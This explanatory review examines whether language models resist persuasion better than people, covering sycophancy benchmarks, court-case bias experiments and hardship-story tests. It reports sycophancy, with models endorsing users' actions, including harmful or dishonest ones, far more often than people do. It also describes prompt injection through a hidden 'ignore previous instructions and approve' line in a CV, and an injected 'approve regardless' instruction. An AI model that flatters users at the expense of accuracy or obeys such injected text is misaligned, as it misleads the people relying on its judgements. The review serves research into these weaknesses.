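# Whether AI Systems Are Harder to Persuade Than People, and What That Means for Collective Decisions

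## Persuasion, resistance and how both are measured

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. It is an agent when it also takes actions over many steps, such as buying, negotiating or voting. People judge poorly when sympathy, praise, confident lies or claims they have heard often sway them. If language models were harder to sway, that would be a reason to let them judge or mediate disputes or vote on somebody's behalf, and if they were easier to sway, it would be a reason not to.

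Whether AI systems are harder to persuade than people depends on the kind of influence, because both people and language models can resist one kind and yield to another. A juror may be unmoved by tears and still give in to a colleague who keeps insisting. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, built a test of 600 multiple-choice questions in which the user pushes back on the model's answer by expressing plain doubt, claiming that some authority disagrees, or proposing a particular wrong option. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, reanalysed Sinha's logs and ran the test on three more models. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, dropped a correct answer only 3.9% of the time when the user proposed a wrong one. But it got 79.1% of questions right at first and stayed right through all three kinds of pushback on only 29.8%, so doubt and authority must have caused most of the failures.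 Gemma3-4B, a small Google model from 2025, had a failure rate 36.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed an expert disagreed than when the user expressed plain doubt. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark paper on the same weakness, notes that the parts of an earlier test, Syco-bench, correlated at less than 0.3, so a model's score on one part was a poor guide to its score on another.

Persuasion here means an attempt to change what someone believes, says or decides by communicating with them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds, from a communication textbook, that persuasion must be intentional and not coercive. Susceptibility is how much a decision shifts because of something that should not affect it. It does not require a persuader, since a familiar claim can seem truer even when nobody is arguing for it. It also excludes some successful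 persuasion, because a sound correction should affect a decision. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded*, use "susceptibility" more broadly, for any shift from a model's initial response under persuasive prompting, though they too argue that increasing resistance alone is the wrong goal.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The developer's instructions, the user's question, the documents in the case and the model's own earlier replies are all part of one sequence, and anything in it can change the probabilities. A plea for mercy in a case file can therefore change them whether or not it is relevant to the case, but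 only an experiment can show whether it changes the verdict.

A language model trained only to predict text could continue it in any style found in its training data. Developers use human ratings to shape how the model replies. People compare alternative replies and mark the better one. The developers then train a second system, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that both raters and preference models can favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting habit of agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy.

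A model receives instructions and evidence in a single sequence, with no inherent boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. A human recruiter would recognise the line as an applicant's attempt to influence the decision, but the model may follow it as an instruction. Developers can lower this risk by marking the evidence as evidence and training models to give instructions priority, but David C doubts that such measures will ever remove it. Persuasion experiments on models therefore have an ambiguity that experiments on people mostly lack, because a sentence in a witness statement that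 changes a model's decision may have worked as an argument or as a command.

### Resistance and selectivity

Resistance is the tendency to keep a judgement despite attempts to change it, whether good or bad. Selectivity is how much more often a party changes its mind for good arguments than for bad ones. Suppose a person changes their mind for 60% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones, model A for 30% and 5%, and model B for 5% of both. Model B is the most resistant but has no selectivity, because it changes its mind equally often for good and bad arguments.

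The choice between the person and model A is less obvious. Subtract the bad changes from the good and the person leads, by 30 points to 25. Divide instead, and model A accepts six good arguments for every bad one, against the person's two (if it hears equal numbers of each). What matters in practice is the mix of arguments that actually arrives. Let *g* be the share of good ones, and suppose that every good argument accepted corrects an error and every bad one accepted creates an error. The net gain per argument is then

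*g* × (rate of change for good arguments) − (1 − *g*) × (rate of change for bad arguments).

The person does better than model A only when more than about 45% of the arguments are good. Below about 31%, even model B does better than the person, so being hard to persuade is an advantage in a setting like an inbox full of scams. Model B never does better than model A, because model A is no easier to mislead and learns more.

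Sinha's test measures this property directly. Its score, correction selectivity, is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a right suggestion, minus the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. These are some of the values that Nee and colleagues report:

| Model (year of release) | Abandons a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
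| GPT-4o (2024) | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B (2025) | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B (2025) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

SmolLM3-3B accepts every correction, but this isn't evidence of good judgment, because the model adopts whatever option the user names. Wrong suggestions move Gemma3-4B more often than right ones. The two small models at the foot of the table answered under a stricter format than the others, so close comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. No people took the test.

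Model B has a real counterpart. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model of the time, only to resist persuasion. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 65% when another speaker argued for a wrong answer, but fell from 66% to 22% when the other speaker was right. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. The researchers caution that an experimenter sees only outputs, and can't tell whether a model's belief has changed or it is only expressing agreement.

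The trade-off between resisting misleading hints and accepting valid ones looks smaller in a newer model. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that, on a set of 500 problems, GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, accepted none of the misleading hints when a checking procedure was added, but rejected 12% of the valid ones. Simpler self-correction methods accepted all the valid hints and roughly 8 to 11% of the misleading ones. That comparison didn't test people either. Even high selectivity doesn't make a party impartial, since it can weigh every argument well and still start out favouring one side.

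### The cue experiment

Most of the evidence on susceptibility comes from one experimental design. The experimenter writes a case, such as a tenant's appeal against an eviction, and a second version that adds only a cue that should not affect the decision, such as a line about the death of the tenant's dog. The experimenter then collects many decisions on each version and measures susceptibility to the cue as the difference in how often the tenant wins. If the tenant wins 50% of the time without the line about the dog and 60% with it, the shift is 10 percentage points.

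Percentage points are easy to read, but they treat a move from 50% to 56% like a move from 2% to 8%, although the second quadruples the rate. Cohen's *h* corrects for this by stretching the scale near its ends:

*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂),

where *p*₁ is the proportion with the cue, *p*₂ the proportion without it, and the angles are in radians. A move from 50% to 60% gives about 0.20, which by the usual convention is a small effect (0.5 is medium and 0.8 large). The choice of measure can decide who looks weaker. If a cue moves people from 50% to 60% and a model from 2% to 8%, people shift more in points, 10 against 6, while the model shifts more in *h*, 0.29 against 0.20.

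The transformation also gives each proportion a variance of roughly 1/*n*, whatever the proportion is. With *n* independent decisions on each version, the standard error of *h* is about √(2/*n*). With 100 decisions per version, the margin of error is ±0.28, too wide to distinguish a shift from 50% to 60% from chance. Shrinking the margin to the size of that shift takes nearly 200 decisions per version. Running one case 200 times doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only how the model treats that case.

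A bare comparison can also mislead about the cause of a shift. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, use a design that deals with several of the traps at once. Each of their 36 scenarios fixes one claim, for instance that a patient should receive antibiotics, and comes in four versions: with or without a relevant new fact, and with or without a demand from someone who has a stake in the outcome. The versions without the demand still mention that person, so the mere presence of a manager or a customer doesn't pass for pressure. The effect of pressure is then the average of two differences:

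*P* = ½ [(shift under pressure without the new fact) + (shift under pressure with it)].

The effect of evidence is calculated the same way, with the roles exchanged. Half the scenarios push towards the claim and half against it, so that a habit of saying yes isn't mistaken for susceptibility. Guo and Cui also count changes in either direction, because a model whose answers sometimes move with the push and sometimes against it can show an average change of zero. Their main trials used two small open models, Qwen3-8B (2025) and Llama3.1-8B (2024). Even with these precautions, broad differences between the models could change with the choice of control, the sampling settings or the answer format, so a ranking of models from a single benchmark deserves some suspicion.

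The hardest part may be deciding that a cue is irrelevant. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed models the same evidence against their wrong answers, once as a reference note and once as the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B corrected itself in 53.7% of cases with the reference note and 40.0% with the opinion, a gap of 13.7 points (*h* of about 0.28). It is unclear whether this gap is a weakness, because a reference note may well deserve more trust than a stranger's opinion, even when the words are the same. *Resist and Update* (2026) removes this doubt by stating how reliable the user is. If two answers start out equally likely and a user who is right 80% of the time picks one, its probability should rise to 80%. If the user is right only half the time, the same message carries no information and the probability should stay at 50%. The experimenter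 knows the right response in both cases, but the setting is much tidier than any real dispute.

### What counts as a human baseline

None of these experiments can show that models are harder or easier to persuade than people unless people are tested too. People's results on the same material are the human baseline, and comparisons differ a good deal in how well they provide one.

The strongest comparison gives people and models the same material and the same task. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, also recommends giving both the same instructions, testing the exact items and wordings on people if this hasn't been done, and reporting which population those people come from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for details of the number of participants, their resources and incentives, and how long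 they spent. These matter because a bored participant on a flat fee may give in for reasons unrelated to the argument.

Human figures borrowed from earlier studies are weaker evidence because the wording, the population and sometimes the decade differ. A famous experiment is also probably in the model's training text. Ivanova warns against well-known test items because a model may have memorised the answers. A model that has memorised the results of a classic bias study can appear unbiased when tested on it.

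The weakest studies are those with no data on people, and all the model results given so far come from such studies. They can rank models against each other and show that a weakness exists, but they can't show that models are harder to persuade than people.

A study can include human participants without testing whether they are easier to persuade than AI systems. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 (2025), questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news source gave a different figure. The models moved about as far toward figures that took them away from the truth as toward figures that brought them closer. The study also surveyed 299 American users about how a model ought to behave, but did not give them the numerical questions, so it does not show whether people would have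 been more discerning.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares how people and models responded to the same arguments. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, from GPT-4o-mini (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), judged the same replies while playing the part of the original poster. Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded the human posters 41.67% of the time, and persuaded the models 24.34% of the time on average. This suggests that models may be harder to persuade with emotion alone, but only about 60 replies, or 1% of the total, were of this kind. The human rate also depends on the sample, which the researchers built so that half the replies had succeeded.

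The posters and the models saw the same material, but the posters were deciding what they themselves thought, while the models were playing a role. The choice of role had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the models as outside observers who had to predict whether the poster would change their mind, all eight became more resistant. The error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) imply that it judged about 80% of the replies persuasive when it played the poster and about 20% when it observed, an *h* of roughly 1.27. People's rate was 50% by construction. The same model therefore looks far easier or far harder to persuade than people on the same replies, depending on the role the prompt assigns. Neither result measures the model's own decisions. To find out how a model would rule on a planning appeal, a council has to give it the file and ask for a ruling.

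## Emotional appeals and sympathy

Court cases are a good way to test the effect of sympathy, because legal researchers have already given real judges different versions of the same case. Anyone can give those versions to a language model and compare its rulings with the judges'.

### Two court cases put to judges and to models

In 2016 Holger Spamann of Harvard and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin published an experiment with US federal judges (University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*). Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The case is an appeal in a war crimes trial, taken from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions vary whether the defendant is portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether the lower court's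 decision agrees with precedent (the earlier rulings that courts normally follow) or departs from it.

A judge who goes only by precedent upholds a decision that agrees with earlier rulings and overturns one that doesn't, whoever the defendant is. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the 31 judges showed the opposite pattern. The decisions of law students in the same experiment resembled the model's.

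This comparison is much better than most because the judges, the students and the model all had the same material and the same task, but it is small. If the researchers spread 31 judges evenly over four versions, each version had about eight, and the sympathy comparison set 15 judges against 16. The margin of error on *h* is then about ±0.7, so only a shift at least as big as one from 50% to 82% would clearly stand out from chance. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026, describes the human result more mildly, with the defendant's character influencing the judges "at the margins". The study also used only one underlying case, and GPT-4o's training text may have included the 2016 findings.

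*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes Posner and Saran's attempts to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges, in a summary that they had Anthropic's model Claude write and then edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran count the model's resemblance to students against it, because they assume that experienced judges judge better than students do.

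Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, someone gives a friend a lift, they have an accident, and the injured friend sues. The court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule settles the matter by a stated fact, such as where the accident happened, while a standard requires the court to weigh several considerations, such as which state has the closest connection with the dispute.

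GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges reportedly did so 52% of the time. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, while GPT-5 followed it equally well under both. The gap in accuracy doesn't measure sympathy, because a judge can miss the correct answer out of pity for the passenger or by misreading the file. The University of Chicago Law School report mentions factual and legal errors among the judges' answers. Which result is legally correct is also easier to dispute under a standard, which deliberately leaves a court some room.

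### Hardship stories and fixed thresholds

Most official decisions are more like a loan application than an appeal in a war crimes trial. For *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) wrote nine cases, three each from lending, emergency triage and university appeals, and gave them to eight models. Five of the models came out in 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-32B and an update of DeepSeek V3), and the other three were older open models.

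In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version adds a vivid story of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden, to test whether any extra text changes a model's decision. A third version raises the score to 700, so the correct decision becomes approval and a model that refuses every applicant gets it wrong.

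The hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Chun and Elkins report an effect size (*h*) of 0.003. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. The models could change their decisions, since they responded correctly in 82.2% of trials when the evidence changed.

The models may simply have been following the prompts, which said that personal stories were inadmissible. When Chun and Elkins removed this warning and labelled the story "applicant statement", the shift was still only +1.0 point. In the hardest version, they also deleted the inadmissibility clauses from the rules and placed the story among the facts of the case, and the shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. Because this interval extends past 3 points, the limit they had set for a negligible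 effect, a modest effect remains possible in the version that most resembles an ordinary application form. In a further trial, DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model whose reasoning is visible, mentioned the story in every reasoning trace for a hardship case and rejected it as irrelevant, much as GPT-4o had done with the defendant's character.

Chun and Elkins compare their effect of 0.003 with human effects of 0.3 to 0.8 and describe a gap of about a hundred times. No people took part in their study, and nobody checked with human readers whether the stories were moving. The human figures come from reviews of older research on other questions. One review, of 136 studies, concerns framing in the narrower sense, where people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. The closest match is a review of 48 studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence,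 with effects of about 0.30 to 0.45. But inadmissible evidence, such as a confession the police obtained unlawfully, can be a real sign of guilt, while an applicant's sad story contains no such information about a credit score.

The factor of a hundred is also too precise, because it comes from dividing by a number very close to zero that the experiment could not measure that closely. At an approval rate of about one third, the upper end of the confidence interval, +1.4 points, corresponds to an *h* of about 0.03. The data therefore support a gap of at least tenfold from the lowest human figure, if that is the right figure to use. This is still a large difference. Chun and Elkins call a study of people on identical cases the most important next step.

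The most useful control shows that this resistance is narrow, since a model can disregard a plea completely and still reverse its decision because of a single sentence. The control added one line before the description of the model's role, telling it to approve regardless. The approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, an *h* of about 1.1. Seven of the eight models complied substantially. DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B approved every application, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed (+0.1 points). The line was placed where a developer's instructions go, so obeying it was not the same mistake as obeying an applicant. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the applicant had hidden the line in the hardship story, as the candidate in the National Cyber Security Centre's example hid one in a CV.

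### Jurors, victims and prestigious defendants

The results are more mixed when the task is to form an impression of a person. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* summarises a study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which three models from 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for a guilty verdict, but they shared some human biases. They judged White defendants more harshly, although race should not affect a verdict at all. They also believed more strongly in the defendant's guilt when the complainant had reported the assault sooner, though it is debatable whether the timing of a report is relevant.

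*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports related tests on five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, and the Instant and Thinking versions of ChatGPT 5. One test concerns the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of a person's character because somebody has wronged them. In the mildest case, a student lends her tablet to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student does the same thing in both versions, so her moral rating should not change. The other tests concern halo effects, in which a favourable trait such as prestige influences an unrelated judgement.

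| What changes between versions | People, in earlier studies | Models tested by Liu |
|---|---|---|
| The classmate breaks the student's tablet | Her moral rating rises by 0.5 on a 9-point scale | Rises by 0.5 to 1.9 |
| The company that discriminated is a prestigious one | Compensation is 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is about 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
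| The expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

In these figures, being a victim raised a person's rating by about 1.1 points on average among the models, compared with 0.5 among people, and an expert's university had less effect on the models. Both differences are uncertain. Liu took the human results from earlier studies and altered the stories so that the models wouldn't recognise them, so people and models judged different texts. Each model answered each version only ten times, and each row of the table depends on a single story. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to give usable answers for the last two rows. Individual answers also varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

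Liu also tested whether models rate a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy lower than one who had not. People rated such victims 0.9 points lower. Only the two ChatGPT versions rated both kinds of victim, and they gave every victim 9 out of 9. Ratings at the top of the scale could easily hide a penalty, so this is weak evidence that the models don't have one.

The largest study in this group, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), tested how defendants' statements affect the verdicts of models playing jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then made 432,000 decisions in all. Each model played twelve characters, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. The statements pleaded for sympathy, justified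 the act, expressed remorse, or mixed these. Wu scored each verdict for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious charge.

Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts didn't change when the defendant spoke. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.55 among jurors played by Gemini 3 Flash to a rise of 0.59 among those played by Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, became more lenient in 7.9% of cases and harsher in 13.7%. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was about as likely to become harsher as more lenient.

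Wu's further analysis used an expert's ratings of how emotionally powerful each statement was. In a modest majority of the models, more powerful statements went with lower severity, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was among those that reacted the other way. If stronger emotion tends to help but making a statement tends to hurt, something else in the statements is probably causing the harm, and the jurors' written reasons suggest what it might be. Some jurors took remorse as an admission, and one played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 complained of "inconsistent statements" and convicted a defendant it had acquitted when there was no statement. A juror may be right to react to an admission or an inconsistency. Unlike Chun and Elkins's hardship stories, these statements contained claims about what had happened, so a changed verdict is not by itself a sign of susceptibility.

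Wu found a clearer bias in how jurors treated defendants whose background suited their own politics. Jurors were more lenient towards these defendants and harsher towards the rest. The effect was significant in most of the models, with GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 among those showing the strongest effects, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. However, the prompt had told the models to play characters with a political leaning, and a model that plays a partisan convincingly will produce partisan verdicts. Wu compares the results with earlier research on human juries, including an experiment in which 66% to 75% of jurors kept their first impression. The human results are closely similar, but those jurors heard different cases.

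### Emotional wording and emotional roles

People also express emotion when asking ordinary questions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, and Llama 3.3-70B, from 2024. They added a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, which ranged from school mathematics and medicine to everyday social situations. The added sentence usually had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy was most stable in mathematics and medicine and varied more on the social questions, where a person's feelings may be relevant to the answer.

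Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", added little. Sentences written by four graduate students gave broadly similar results to those from GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick the emotion for each question, and its choices raised accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion. So emotional wording can help or hurt depending on the question, and these effects partly cancel in an average. A person who writes one heartfelt letter can't exploit this, but someone who could try many versions on the same model might do better. However, Zhao and colleagues trained their program to find right answers and did not test whether it could produce wrong ones. They also did not test people, and none of their questions involved a litigant or applicant who stood to gain.

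Telling a model that it has an emotion can change its choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Without any emotion in the prompt, the model nearly always took the option with the higher average value. When the prompt asked it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When asked to simulate anger, it gambled more, even where the average return was lower than the sure sum.

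Frightened people also tend to play safe and angry people to take risks, but experiments find much milder shifts in people than in models. The likely reason is that the emotional prompt works as an instruction about how to behave. In the paper's example, a model works out that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. Tak and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly, by adding a pattern associated with an emotion. This produced shifts that were smaller and more like those seen in people, but less reliable. An applicant who describes being afraid gives a model a fact about the applicant, whereas a prompt that tells the model to be afraid changes its task. Wu's jurors had similar instructions, since each had a character to play.

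### A clear rule or an open judgement

The near-zero results come from tasks in which a rule settles the answer, and most of the larger effects come from tasks that involve judging how good, credible or guilty somebody is. Part of the difference may arise because the same change in odds moves the approval rate less when the rules have almost decided the case. Suppose a hardship story multiplies the odds of approval by one and a half. In an evenly balanced case, the approval rate rises from 50% to 60%, an *h* of 0.20. In a case with an approval rate of 1%, it rises to about 1.5%, an *h* of 0.04. A model that is swayed by hardship stories could therefore appear almost unaffected by them when every applicant is clearly above or below a threshold. A shift of half a percentage point would fall well within Chun and Elkins' confidence interval.

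The choice of cases also affects the comparison with people. Researchers who study juries have good reason to choose balanced cases, because they can't detect an influence in a case that everyone decides the same way. Some of the difference between models and people may therefore arise because the models were given easier cases.

Two of Chun and Elkins's university appeals were less clear to the models than intended, since the models responded wrongly to changed evidence about half the time. The hardship stories still had no detectable effect in those two cases. They also wrote three cases with no certain answer. The average shift in these was +2.3 points, and in one, where an official had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", it was +8.2. The interval for that case runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so the shift could be chance, but the true effect could also be as large as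 the effect on people.

Chun and Elkins note that legal exceptions also make it harder to separate feeling from evidence, and they tried to leave out rules under which hardship might legally count. Where the law lets an official waive a requirement because of hardship, the hardship story is part of the evidence. In five further immigration cases, the stories raised favourable decisions by a tiny 0.8 points (interval 0.4 to 1.1), and most of that came from a few combinations of model and case. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, shifted by 6.1 points. An asylum case with an account of torture but a fixed filing deadline produced no shift in any model.

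The instructions a model receives also matter, apart from the difficulty of the case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written cases in which the legal rule and a just outcome could conflict, and produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. The experiments compared people and models directly on the same kind of decision, with far more data and a wider range of people than the study of the war crimes appeal.

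It also corrects the earlier finding that prompting has no effect. When Katz and Zamir asked the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would decide, the models became somewhat less rigid but stayed far more rigid than people. Adding precedents changed little, which seems at odds with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war crimes case. Perhaps a precedent affects a model's decision when it supplies the rule, but adds nothing when the prompt already states one.

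So indifference to sympathy doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the models. It depends a good deal on what the prompt asks them to go by, whereas a person given the same instruction still gives some weight to the other side. This fits the behaviour of the models that Wu told to be jurors with a background and a political outlook. It also means that the wording of a task has a great deal of influence over the outcome. An open standard does not always make a model responsive to sympathy, since GPT-5 applied the law as reliably under a standard as under a rule in the lift case. Perhaps the answer was clear under both, or perhaps GPT-5 treats any legal question as having a correct answer.

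No one has yet tested people and current models on the same hardship story in cases of increasing difficulty. Without that experiment, the evidence that models resist sympathy better than people is good for decisions under a stated legal rule but thin for other decisions. For example, a housing office might have a model add up points for each applicant, then ask it which of two tied families deserves the flat. The near-zero figures apply to adding up the points. Choosing between the families involves no threshold, and the model must rely mostly on their stories.

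## Flattery and agreement with the speaker

If a language model handles letters to a housing office, an applicant might change its decision by adding a compliment to a hardship story. The model might also take the applicant's side simply because the applicant is the one talking to it. Most of the evidence concerns this second possibility, a form of sycophancy. It counts as susceptibility because who is asking should not affect who is right.

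### From a slight preference to a strong habit

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with the people who rate a model's replies during training. Suppose they compare two replies that are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and they choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. The preference model, which learns to predict such choices, gives each reply a score *r* such that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

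Equal scores give a probability of 50%. To reproduce the raters' 60%, the agreeable reply's score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

When the developers adjust the language model to these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp(*r*(reply)/β),

where π₀ is the probability of the reply before this stage, π is the probability after it, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁴, or about 55 (58 without rounding). A model that used to agree half the time would now agree about 98% of the time.

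The weak penalty turns a slight preference into a strong tendency. At β = 1, the model would agree 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, even if raters chose the agreeable reply just 52% of the time, the model's rate of agreement would rise from 50% to 69%.

This calculation assumes that raters favour agreement equally on every question, that the preference model learns this preference exactly, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Its least realistic assumption is that nothing else about the two replies affects their scores. If raters prefer a correct reply to an incorrect one 80% of the time, correctness adds about 1.4 to a reply's score. Agreeing with a false claim then gains 0.4 and loses 1.4, so training should teach the model to disagree. If so, sycophancy should be most common where raters can't easily tell which reply is right, such as when someone asks whether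 they behaved badly at a wedding.

Real training seems to depart from this account more fundamentally, because sycophancy can rise before a model learns from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training: SmolLM3 3B and OLMo 3 7B, both from 2025, and Tülu 3 8B, from 2024. These models learned to imitate example answers before they learned from preferences. SmolLM3's average score on a test of social sycophancy, which covers habits such as reassuring users and accepting their version of events, rose from 41% after it had learned to predict text to 77% after the imitation stage. Preference training then lowered it slightly, to 74%. Across three tests on each of the three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of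 4.2 percentage points.

One of the largest late increases came from a training stage with no raters. OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points while it was being rewarded for answers that a program can check.

The preference data did favour agreement. In all three models, the preferred replies matched an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones. But the models were already sycophantic by then. Human preferences may have entered earlier, since larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence, and their results may not hold for large commercial models. The calculation shows how a small bias could grow, but that may not be the main cause of sycophancy.

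Developers don't always notice sycophancy before release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against its sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as a warning about testing. In a study that compared models with people, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, already endorsed the user's actions in 91% of the advice replies that took a clear side.

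### How often models side with the person asking

That study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models. Four were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven were from 2024. The models replied to three kinds of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault
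- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The main result was that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of text, which had gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, and the models did so in about 87% on average. That 48-point gap corresponds to an *h* of about 1.06 and means the models endorsed the user more than twice as often.

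The advice requests provide the best comparison with people. Cheng and colleagues chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. Individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with the forum too, but the researchers report that the result holds when they use the judgements of paid online workers instead. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear side, but the published counts include no human replies for comparison.

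Even for the advice requests, the human replies came from professional columnists or were the ones Reddit users had voted for most. Such advisers write for an audience and may be blunter than a friend would be in private. The measure also leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were most of the data. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, these made up 57% to 86% of the AI advice replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. Clear endorsements made up 39% of all GPT-5's advice replies and 12% of all the human ones. Most of the models still sided with the person asking more often than people did, but two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were about level with people.

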